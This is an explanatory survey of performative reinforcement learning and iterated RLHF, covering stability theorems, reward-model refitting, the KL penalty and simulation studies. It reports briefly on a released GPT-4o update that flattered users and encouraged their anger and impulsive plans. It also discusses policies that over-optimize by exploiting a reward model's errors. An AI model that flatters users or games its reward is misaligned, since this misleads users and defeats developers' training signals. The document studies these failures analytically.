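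But a smaller penalty works in this case. When the transitions are fixed, the set of possible occupancy measures doesn't change, so the contraction argument for predictors applies directly, with strong convexity $\lambda$ and smoothness 1. Any $\lambda$ above 0.01 is then enough. At $\lambda=0.02$, each round at least halves the distance to the stable solution, and the penalty never exceeds 1. The dual argument is needed only when the transitions also respond to the policy, and the theorem then requires an even larger $\lambda$. If $\varepsilon_p$ is also 0.01, $\lambda$ has to be about 2 million.

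Mandal and colleagues also bound the reward lost to the penalty. With a suitable $\lambda$, the stable solution earns less than the best policy for the same environment by at most an amount of order $S^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r+S\varepsilon_p)/(1-\gamma)^6$. This bound goes to zero as the sensitivities do, but in the example with 10 states and fixed transitions it is about 316,000, ignoring constant factors, while no policy can earn more than 10. They expect a more careful analysis to improve the bound.

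A bank can score any predictor on the records it has collected, but the station learns nothing about new songs while its policy plays only hits. The finite-sample version of the theorem therefore assumes that the deployed policy has some chance of taking every action that the best policy for its environment would take. It also requires $\lambda$ to be twice as large, and halving the final error takes about 16 times as many samples.

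### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation where several agents steer one actor across a grid. One agent, the learner, proposes a direction at each step, and the others, the followers, can override it by majority. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The penalties are 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse kind, 0.5 for a hazardous one and 0.05 for an override. Each follower plans on its own faulty map, in which every cell except the start and goal had a 30% chance of being redrawn at random, so some overrides are unnecessary or harmful.

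After each deployment, the followers adjust to the learner's new policy, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply they react. They randomize among actions when $\beta$ is low, but when it is high they nearly always take the action that looks best to them, so a slight change in the learner's policy can flip their choice. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 and ran for 1,000 rounds each.

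With $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the followers reacted smoothly but not when $\beta=200$. With $\beta=10$, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ increased. Taking a single gradient step per round also converged if the step was small, and did so fastest when the step size was close to $1/\lambda$. When the learner had only sampled trajectories, it got close to the stable solution, and more trajectories brought it closer.

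In the simulation, as in the theorem, smoother responses and heavier penalties help the policy stop changing. A penalty weight of 1 is far smaller than the theorem's figures. These results mostly concern whether the policy settles, rather than how much reward it earns afterwards.

### Slow responses, bad data and large problems

The theorem assumes that the environment adjusts fully after each deployment. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new rewards and transitions depend on the previous ones as well as on the policy. They assume that the influence of the previous rewards and transitions is below 1, so the environment settles if the developer keeps the same policy in place. Retraining after every round still converges with enough regularization. Waiting several rounds between retrainings reduces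 the number of retrainings needed, and it also reduces the regularization needed if the environment responds weakly to the policy.

Their own method keeps each policy for several rounds and then trains on data from all of them, with more weight on recent rounds. The older data are still useful if the environment changes slowly. With five rounds per policy, the bound on samples per round is about a quarter of the bound for delayed retraining when the past has an influence of 0.9, and about half when the influence is 0.5. In their simulations, this method converged fastest and found the best solutions.

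Some of the data may also be fake, as when attackers flood a recommender system with false accounts. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) allows an adversary to replace a fixed share of the data points with anything, and assumes that the deployed policy tries every action in every state with some minimum frequency. Its version of retraining uses averages that extreme values can't distort much. It converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves the error.

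*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the framework to large state spaces. It replaces the table of states with a linear description based on a limited number of features, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, which can be infinite. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) considers several learners in a shared environment. It studies games with a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by switching policies. If the environment isn't too sensitive to their policies, a stable equilibrium exists, and learners who each follow their own gradient get close to one.

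### Aiming for the optimal policy

All of these methods would leave the radio station playing only hits. Two methods from late 2025 try to find the optimal policy instead.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. They assume that the rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. If the bonus has enough weight relative to how strongly the environment responds, every policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Their algorithm can therefore search for an optimal policy through small improvements, which it finds without derivatives by comparing pairs of slightly altered policies. It can get as close to the optimum as desired, but halving the error takes about 16 times as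 many policy evaluations.

The new algorithm was tested in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. A policy that chooses evenly earns 0.25 a step, and one that always takes the same action earns 1. The even policy is stable because all actions earn the same in the environment it induces, and there is a bonus for varying them. Retraining that started from the even policy stayed there. The new algorithm started from the same policy and found a much better one, using 2,000 policy evaluations in each of 401 rounds. Outside a simulation, each of those 800,000 or so evaluations would mean deploying a policy and waiting for people to respond.

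The theorem does not cover this success. By symmetry, no small change to the even policy gives a first-order improvement, so the even policy would have to be optimal if the theorem's conditions held. It is not optimal, even counting the entropy bonus, so the bonus must have been too small for the theorem to apply.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, work out the slope of the performative value directly. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, it is

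$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}_{\pi_\theta}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big[A_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta+\nabla_\theta\log P_{\pi_\theta}\big)+\nabla_\theta r_{\pi_\theta}\Big],$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better the action was than the policy's average. Ordinary policy gradient methods use only the $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ term. The other two give the policy credit for making good transitions more likely and for raising the rewards themselves. For a station that plays only hits, the ordinary term is zero, but the reward term is 0.2, so the station should try some new songs. When new songs make up a quarter of the total, the two terms are $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and cancel out.

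To use this formula, the learner has to know or estimate how the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies. Even in the best case analysed, the learned policy's value can still fall short of the optimum by an amount of order $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 10, so the theorem would allow a learned policy with value 0 even when the optimal policy has the maximum possible value of 10.

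The experimental results are better. In a grid world, averaged over 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the method reached a return of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Standard retraining and the method of Rank and colleagues stayed near zero. Standard retraining also produced the steadiest policy, which barely changed between rounds. According to Basu and colleagues, the grid world is the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how far this comparison generalizes.

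### Mixtures of policies

Farina and Perdomo showed that, for predictors, a random mixture of models can be stable no matter how the data respond. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this result does not extend to policies.

Here is a version of his counterexample with invented details. A courier makes each delivery in two legs and can take a north or south road on each leg. Thieves learn the courier's policy, wait on both legs on whichever side it uses more, and stop half of the deliveries that pass them. Suppose the courier picks at random between two almost even policies, one leaning slightly north and the other slightly south. On each leg, about a quarter of the deliveries are lost, so $0.75^2$, or about 56%, arrive.

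If the courier always goes north and the thieves don't change their behavior, every delivery arrives during the half of the time the thieves are in the south, and 25% arrive during the half they are in the north. The average is 62.5%, which is higher than the mixture's 56%, so the mixture is not stable. Changing only one leg would gain nothing, since $0.75\times0.75$ is still 56%. The courier has to switch both legs together to gain, so the problem doesn't arise when there is only one decision. Mandal proves that in this kind of example every mixture leaves room for such a gain.

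He therefore separates global stability, which compares a mixture with every other policy, from local stability, which evaluates a change in one state as if the policy stayed the same everywhere else. The courier's mixture is locally stable, or arbitrarily close to it. A simple learning rule finds a locally stable mixture in any environment, even one whose response to the policy jumps. In each state, the rule gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have done well, with more weight on states the policy visits often. With 10 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1, a tenth of the highest possible value, takes about 69,000 deployments.

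Mandal's global stability result requires a limit on how far the transitions can move. If they always stay within a total distance of 0.01 from some reference, a similar rule gets within $0.01\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$ of stability in the long run. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is 9, where the maximum possible is 10, so the guarantee is weak unless the transitions hardly respond to the policy or the horizon is short.

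### Putting the human inside the environment

The radio station could also use an ordinary decision process. If a listener enjoys a hit more after a few new songs, the station can include the listener's recent history in the state, such as how many of the last ten songs were new. The rewards and transitions are then fixed functions of this larger state, and standard reinforcement learning can find a good mix of songs because it credits each new song for the listener's later enjoyment of the hits.

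This works when the policy influences people through what it does to them, and when the developer can observe or infer the result. It doesn't work well when people respond to the policy as a whole. Someone who hears that the station plays only hits may never tune in, so no song played to that person caused the response. A pedestrian who knows that self-driving cars always brake may step in front of one without having encountered one before. Such responses depend on what the policy would do in situations that may never occur, and the notation $P_\pi$ allows for this. It also suits responses that happen between deployments, outside the period over which the policy's rewards are summed.

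The choice affects what the system learns to do. With the listener's tastes in the state, training rewards the station for changing those tastes whenever that leads to more reward later. Under repeated retraining, each new policy takes the listeners' current responses as given and gets no credit for changing them, although it may change them anyway. A performatively optimal policy does get that credit. (If the listener's tastes also define the reward, somebody has to decide which tastes count, those from before the change or those from after it.)

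The model of Rank and colleagues lies between the two. If we treat the current rewards and transitions as one large state, and the choice of policy as the action, then the rule that produces the next environment is fixed. A developer could in principle plan in this larger process and choose today's policy partly for its effect on next year's users. But the developer can only estimate the state, which would be a complete description of how people respond, and every step would require a new deployment.

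## How does a reward model retrained on human preferences fit the framework?

Iterated RLHF contains both a predictor and a policy. The reward model is the predictor, because it forecasts which of two responses a person will choose. People see the responses of the policy that developers trained on the reward model's scores, but never the scores themselves, much as borrowers see an interest rate but not the forecast behind it.

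Let $r_\theta$ be the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy that results from training on it. Deploying $\theta$ then means training $\pi_\theta$, releasing it and collecting comparisons of its responses. Each comparison involves a person $j$, a prompt $x$, two responses and the person's choice $c$. Under the distribution map $D(\theta)$, its probability is

$$\underbrace{q_\theta(j,x)}_{\text{participation}}\ \underbrace{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}_{\text{response}}\ \underbrace{P_\theta(c\mid j,x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{judgement}}.$$

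The deployed model can influence each of these factors. It determines which responses people compare (the response channel). It affects who uses the system and gives feedback, and what they ask (the participation channel). It also affects how a given person judges a given pair (the judgement channel), for example by accustoming her to long answers with headings over months of use.

Developers can sample from a new policy before releasing it, so they can observe the response channel directly. But predicting how the release will change users or their judgement is as hard as predicting how borrowers will react to a bank.

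| In the framework | At the bank | In iterated RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Default forecast | Reward model |
| What people react to | Interest rate | The policy's responses |
| Data point | Borrower and outcome | Prompt, two responses and a choice |
| Loss | Squared error | $-\log\sigma$(score of chosen − score of rejected) |
| Stable model | Forecast that matches the defaults it leads to | Reward model that refitting to its own policy's comparisons leaves unchanged |

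The loss measures how well the reward model predicts choices, not how good the responses are. The expected loss is at least 0.69 when two responses are equally good, but it can be as low as 0.37 when one is better by two points. A reward model could therefore reduce its performative risk by leading to a policy whose responses are easy to tell apart, even if they are no better.

The loop also fits performative reinforcement learning if we start from the policy. The reward $r_\pi$ is the reward model that developers fit after deploying $\pi$, and a policy is stable if training on that reward model returns the same policy. Both descriptions have the same stable points, but an optimal policy is harder to define. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If one policy scores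 3 under its reward model and another scores 2 under a different one, we therefore can't tell which policy is better unless someone first fixes a common zero.

### The loop in practice

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early example, iterated online RLHF, in which Anthropic's researchers updated reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers compared responses from three sources: the initial models, models whose responses an early reward model had filtered, and policies trained in the weekly loop. The last two sources opened the response channel, because reward models trained on earlier comparisons influenced the responses being compared. The policy had little influence on who took part, because the raters were crowdworkers rather than users of a product.

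Feedback from ordinary users can open all three channels. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses to teach its models, and it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced these ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small group of users who tested the update seemed to like it, but such tests also measured thumbs ratings, so they could easily miss a flaw that users rewarded.

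*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar use of feedback from users of Meta AI, who can press and hold a response to give it a "Love Reaction". The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive one. They combined it with a reward model for safety and another for helpfulness that was fitted to experts' comparisons.

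These documents show that developers train new models on feedback about deployed ones, but not that the deployed models had changed that feedback. ChatGPT's users may have liked being agreed with all along, in which case the updated model learned an existing preference.

### When the choice of responses does no harm

Suppose the policy affects the data only through the response channel, by determining which responses people compare. The same people give feedback, and their preferences stay fixed. Under some conditions, the choice of responses then has no effect on the reward model.

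Take one pair of responses, and let $p$ be the chance that people choose the first. If the reward model puts the first response ahead by $g$ points, its expected loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g)=p$. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a single set of true rewards satisfies this equation for every pair at once. The policy only determines how often each pair appears, which sets the weight of that pair in the average loss. Rewards that minimize every term also minimize the average, whatever the weights.

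The best fit is therefore the same for every policy, as long as the reward model can represent the true rewards, every response has some chance of appearing, and the data are unlimited. In the notation of the retraining theorem, $G(\theta)$ is constant, so retraining finishes after one round. This does not follow from the theorem's threshold, which depends on how far the data move, because here the data may move a long way without changing the best fit.

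*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and its converse, that preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model if the best fit is the same for every way of sampling responses. When nearly all comparisons involve the same two responses, the best fit has to match people's preference between those two. A best fit that stays the same however responses are sampled must therefore match every pair, so one set of rewards explains all the preferences. The paper states the result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result carries over to reward models because DPO minimizes the same loss, with the reward written as a logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy.

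A reward model like Meta's, which predicts a reaction to a single response, requires the chance of a reaction to depend only on the prompt and the response, and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model.

### When it does make a difference

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit a group of raters even if each rater follows it. Suppose response A is two points better than B, and B two points better than C. Half of the raters judge carefully, and the other half choose at random. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% of the time, and A to C 74% of the time. But a Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two figures predicts 83% for A against C. No set of rewards fits all three pairs, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs are common in the data.

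When preferences are cyclic, the reward model's ranking depends on which responses the policy produces most often. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues' condition for the best fit implies that the fitted rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy's responses. If the policy gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, A has the highest win rate because it is usually compared with B. The fitted rewards are about 0.33 for A, 0 for B and $-0.33$ for C, so the reward model ranks A above C, although 70% of people prefer C. Training the policy on these rewards makes A more common. Once A is the most common response, C scores highest, and once C is the most common, B does.

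A reward model that is too simple can also make the policy shift back and forth between longer and shorter answers. Suppose the true rewards of a short, a medium and a long answer are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length. If nearly all comparisons are between short and medium answers, it learns to add a point per step, and the long answer gets the highest score. If the next policy mostly gives medium and long answers, the refitted model subtracts a point per step, and the short answer gets the highest score. Real reward models are far more flexible, but Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF.

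If some responses never appear in the comparisons, the data don't determine their rewards, and the reward model's scores for them are guesses. For example, a kind of response that the policy gives once in a million times will probably not appear among 100,000 comparisons. The condition that every response can appear may still hold in theory, because a language model gives almost every response some tiny probability.

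When data is limited, the policy also affects how precisely developers can fit the reward model. For a reward model that is linear in the features of a response, Liu, Shi and Sun give the information in one comparison as $p(1-p)$ times the square of the difference in features. If the policy's responses become more alike and this difference halves, developers need roughly four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

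All of this assumes that the raters stay the same. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about A and B: one prefers A 88% of the time, and the other prefers B 88% of the time. Their pooled preferences are evenly split, so the reward model scores A and B equally. Suppose the deployed policy then favours A, and half of B's supporters stop using it. The remaining users choose A 63% of the time, and the refitted reward model puts A ahead by about half a point. No one's preferences have changed, and more data from the remaining users won't correct the score. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that developers must first decide which preferences to estimate, such as the average, those of a subgroup or those of each individual.

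If the deployed policy can change how people judge responses, fixed true rewards may not exist. Each policy could lead to different preferences, which would give the reward model a different target each round.

### The mapping of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explicitly connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction in an appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Training against a reward model produces a policy, which determines a distribution over prompts and responses. They call this a version of strategic classification. The policy takes the place of the applicants, since training adjusts its responses to get a higher score.

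They then apply the definitions of stability and optimality to the reward model. They are interested in overoptimization, which happens when a policy scores well by exploiting a reward model's errors. They suggest that a stable reward model would avoid this because it remains the best fit after a policy has trained on it. But it is only the best available fit to that policy's responses, and that fit can still be wrong, as in the examples with cycles and answer lengths.

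Wolf and colleagues' distribution covers prompts and responses but not people's choices. This suits their experiments, where a fixed, larger reward model replaces human raters, but the distribution leaves out the participation and judgement channels.

They also explain why the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't guarantee convergence at a steady rate. They train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. They conclude that the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive, though developers could try to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions.

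### How the KL coefficient sets the sensitivity

The KL penalty is one way to do this. It allows a simple calculation of how far a policy moves when its reward model changes, if training finds the exact optimum. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective. The quantity $r_\theta(x,y)-\tau\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ must then be the same for all responses to a prompt, which gives

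$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\tau}$.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their scores are equal. After a refit, one of them leads by 0.1 points.

| KL coefficient τ | Share of the leading response |
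|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% |

If no score changes by more than $\delta$, at most a share $\delta/(2\tau)$ of the policy's probability moves to other responses. The response channel therefore has a finite sensitivity whenever $\tau$ is positive, but the bound grows as $1/\tau$. Wolf and colleagues used $\tau = 0.0001$. At that value, the bound reaches 1 when scores change by 0.0002 points, so it no longer limits how much probability can move. Their conclusion is right for practical purposes, even though an exactly optimal policy would satisfy the definition of ε-sensitivity.

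A sensitive policy makes retraining unstable only if the fitted rewards depend on what the policy produces. The cycle with 70% preferences shows how the two effects combine. Let the reference policy be an even mix of A, B and C, and let all comparisons come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that, near the even mix, each round multiplies the policy's distance from it by

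$$\frac{4a}{\sqrt3\,\tau},$$

where $a=0.2$ is the amount by which the 70% preference exceeds an even split. This equals $0.46/\tau$. If $\tau$ is above 0.46, a policy that starts near the even mix returns to it, and if $\tau$ is lower, the policy keeps circling. If people were indifferent, $a$ would be zero and any $\tau$ would do.

Mixing in responses from a fixed source also lowers the threshold for $\tau$, which falls to 0.23 if half of the responses come from an even mix. Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, but here it would require $\tau$ to be more than 72. The required $\tau$ grows at least with the square of the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is of little use for language models.

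Resetting the reference to the latest policy after every round weakens the penalty. Suppose the reward model is correct and never changes. After $n$ rounds, the policy is proportional to the original reference times $e^{nr/\tau}$, as if developers had trained once with a coefficient of $\tau/n$. With $\tau=1$, the probability of a response that leads by one point of reward rises from 50% to 73% after one round and to 99.3% after five. The policy is therefore not stable, even though the reward model is. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy trained by a related method with such resets ends up giving only the top response if preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking. With cyclic preferences, the resets prevent the policy from settling at the even mix for any $\tau$.

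These calculations illustrate the mechanism but do not model a real training run. PPO runs for a limited number of steps and may stop far from the optimum, and the formula leaves out people's reactions to the policy.

### Testing the theorem's conditions

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs a strongly convex and smooth loss, a small enough ε, and an exact best fit in every round. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model.

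Like that of other neural networks, a reward model's loss fails the convexity condition in the model's parameters. It isn't strongly convex in the scores either, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. Developers could remove this problem by requiring the average score to be zero. But the loss's curvature with respect to the gap between two scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. This curvature falls from 0.25 for equal scores to 0.045 for a gap of three points and 0.007 for a gap of five, so strong convexity also requires a limit on the gaps.

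Smoothness in the scores is easy to satisfy, because the slope of the loss changes by at most 0.25 per point. Smoothness in the data is harder to satisfy, because it requires a way to measure the distance between responses. Adding "not" barely changes a text but can reverse its meaning, in which case a good reward model should score it very differently.

$\tau$ can limit sensitivity through the response channel, but developers don't know how strongly people react through the other two. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee an exact best fit either. The data also depend on earlier models if developers start each round from the previous policy or if people remember earlier versions.

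The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues, which measures sensitivity in terms of predictions, solves some of these problems. It fits this setting because the policy depends on the reward model only through its scores. Their condition on the slope of the loss holds automatically, because the slope with respect to the gap between two scores never exceeds 1.

But the theorem also requires a limit on how much rarer any data point can become after deployment. If scores span two points, the exact KL-regularized policy can make a pair of responses up to $e^{4/\tau}$ times rarer than under the reference, which is about 55 times for $\tau=1$ and $2\times10^{17}$ times for $\tau=0.1$. A rough calculation with all of the theorem's constants suggests that $\tau$ would have to be above 10 for the theorem to apply. At $\tau=10$, a two-point lead raises a response's share from 50% to only 55%, so the guarantee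 covers only policies that hardly respond to the reward model.

Even then, a network of fixed size would usually get only the theorem's weaker guarantee, which covers squared error but not the loss developers use for comparisons. Mofakhami and colleagues leave open the case where people react to decisions based on a prediction rather than to the prediction itself. This case includes chatbot users, who see the policy's responses but never the reward model's scores.

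## If human preferences stay fixed, does retraining on the policy's own outputs correct errors or entrench them?

No theorem guarantees that iterated RLHF settles on an accurate reward model, so researchers have studied the loop in simulations. The raters in these studies are models, formulas or fixed tables of preferences. The policy cannot change their preferences, so it affects the training data only through the responses it generates. This leaves out much of what happens when people use a chatbot, but it lets researchers measure a reward model's errors exactly, because they know what the rater prefers.

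### Four rounds with a fixed rater

Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the rater. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the rater's choices had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the rater chose between them, and a new reward model was trained on these choices. The policy was then trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

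In the first round, training against the reward model improved the responses for a while and then made them worse. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, the average score the rater gave fell below zero. By then the policy was producing responses very different from those the reward model was trained on.

Further rounds reduced this problem. The reward model's scores moved closer to the rater's, and the policy could move further before its responses got worse. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

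Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because training pushes the policy toward those responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

### More data or newer data

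Each round gives developers more comparisons, and the added ones are of newer responses. To see whether the larger number or the newer responses matter, we can compare three ways of training the fourth-round reward model. In all three, the policy started every round from the same original model.

| Training data in round four | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
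| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Everything from all rounds | 4,000 | Best |

The reward model in round one also had 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement in the first row must come from the newer responses. The policy had drifted towards responses that the old reward model overrated, the rater marked them down, and the new reward model learned to score them lower. This is the correction developers hope for. The last two rows both draw on all four rounds, so the difference between them suggests that the amount of data matters too.

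Pooling also makes each refit depend less on the latest policy, much as the school's forecasts approached 1/2 when it refitted to all past outcomes. But training takes more compute every round, so Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to keep the old information with less compute: averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the reward models' parameters. With 70 million parameters per reward model, these methods did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

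### Policies that don't recover

Continuing to train the latest policy, which developers may prefer to starting over, was risky in these experiments. When each policy continued from the previous one and the reward model used equal samples from all rounds, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. The rater's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy started fresh each time and the data was sampled the same way, results improved in every round.

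Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. A policy that has been trained for a long time gives nearly the same response every time, so it rarely produces a better one, even if the new reward model would score it higher. A more accurate reward model therefore doesn't help much.

As a compromise, the researchers started each round with a policy partway between the previous round's starting point and the policy that round produced. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had gone most wrong did not recover. Starting over each round was the most reliable choice, although it limits how far a policy can improve because each round has to repeat the work of the last.

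### What the usual gradient leaves out

In each round, the policy trains as if its reward model would never change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this is why retraining can fail. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows, and ask how the policy would behave if its training accounted for the reward model's next refit.

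Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta$ the reward model's. Leaving out the prompt, the policy's objective is

$$J(\omega,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\omega\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let $\mathcal L(\omega,\theta)$ be the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses, and let $\theta^*(\omega)$ be the reward model parameters that minimize it. Policy training that accounts for the refit maximizes $F(\omega)=J(\omega,\theta^*(\omega))$, the policy's score under the reward model fitted to its own responses.

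1. Since $\omega$ now affects the score in two ways, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\omega}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{steering}}.$$

2. The fitted reward model is at the minimum of its loss, so $\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\omega,\theta^*(\omega))=0$ for every $\omega$. Differentiating this equation gives $\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}=-H^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}\mathcal L$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in $\theta$.
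3. Changing the policy changes how often each response appears, but not the loss $\ell(y;\theta)$ on a given response. Therefore $\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta^*)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(y)^\top\big]$.
4. The reward model affects $J$ only through its scores, so $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)$ over the policy's responses. Call this $\bar g$.

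Substituting steps 2 to 4 into the steering term gives another policy gradient, with a different reward. The full gradient is the one that ordinary training would use if each response had the reward

$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\theta^*}(y)+\bar g^{\top}I(y),\qquad I(y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta^*).$$

$I(y)$, known in statistics as the influence function, measures how the fitted parameters shift if response $y$ becomes slightly more common in the data. Multiplying it by $\bar g$ gives the resulting change in the policy's average score. Standard RLHF omits this product and uses only $r_{\theta^*}(y)$. The performative policy gradient of Basu and colleagues includes a similar term, which accounts for the policy's effect on the rewards.

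Gauthier and colleagues derive this for a reward model that learns from a score for each response, then extend it to one that learns from comparisons. Both versions assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. In their experiment with a small neural network, that assumption failed at all 81 points they checked.

### Alignment collapse

An invented example shows what can go wrong without the steering term. Suppose the quality of an answer with $y$ paragraphs is $y(6-y)$, which peaks at 9 when the answer has three paragraphs. The reward model can only give the same number of points, $\theta$, for every paragraph. If the policy's answers are all about $y$ paragraphs long, the best fit is $\theta^*=6-y$. A penalty of $0.1y^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. The policy changes its length in small steps, with the reward model refit after each step.

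At three paragraphs, the reward model gives three points per paragraph. Another paragraph appears to add more reward than the penalty subtracts, so the policy writes longer answers. The answers stop growing at five paragraphs, where $\theta^*$ has fallen to 1, equal to the penalty's slope, and the quality is only 5.

At this point the reward model correctly gives the policy's five-paragraph answers 5 points. Its errors are on answers the policy doesn't write. It would give a three-paragraph answer 3 points instead of 9, and a six-paragraph answer 6 points instead of 0. Further retraining on five-paragraph answers leaves these errors in place.

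The usual gradient is zero here, but the steering term is $y\cdot d\theta^*/dy=-5$ because longer answers lower the points per paragraph at the next refit. Including this term would shorten the policy's answers to about 2.7 paragraphs, with a quality of 8.9.

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure to reach this better outcome "alignment collapse." They say that feedback on the exploited responses reinforces the reward model's errors. But feedback from a fixed, honest rater normally corrects the score of the response being rated. In an appendix, they explain more precisely that by the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has shifted to responses where the reward model has other errors.

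The paragraph example is a one-dimensional version of a case they analyse mathematically, in which the reward model is linear with no constant term. Under their conditions, the policy moves only along the direction set by the reward model's initial weights, and it overshoots the best point in that direction.

Foresight helps in these cases because true quality is fixed. If a reward model minimizes squared error and can add a constant to all scores, its average score on the current policy's responses equals their true average quality. Maximizing the average score after the refit, minus the KL penalty, is then the same as maximizing true average quality minus that penalty. This isn't exactly true for comparisons, which don't fix the average score, and it wouldn't hold if the policy could change what raters prefer.

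### When the reward model is flexible enough

The steering term is zero if the reward model can represent the rater's preferences exactly and has learned them. Each response then already has the right score, so making it more common in the data doesn't change the fit. In this case, standard training can ignore the effect of the policy's choice of responses on the data without doing harm.

Even a small improvement in the reward model can be enough. Suppose it could award a base score as well as points per paragraph, and the policy's answers varied slightly in length. The fitted points per paragraph would then be $6-2y$, which is the true slope of quality at the current length. Standard training without any foresight would stop at about 2.7 paragraphs.

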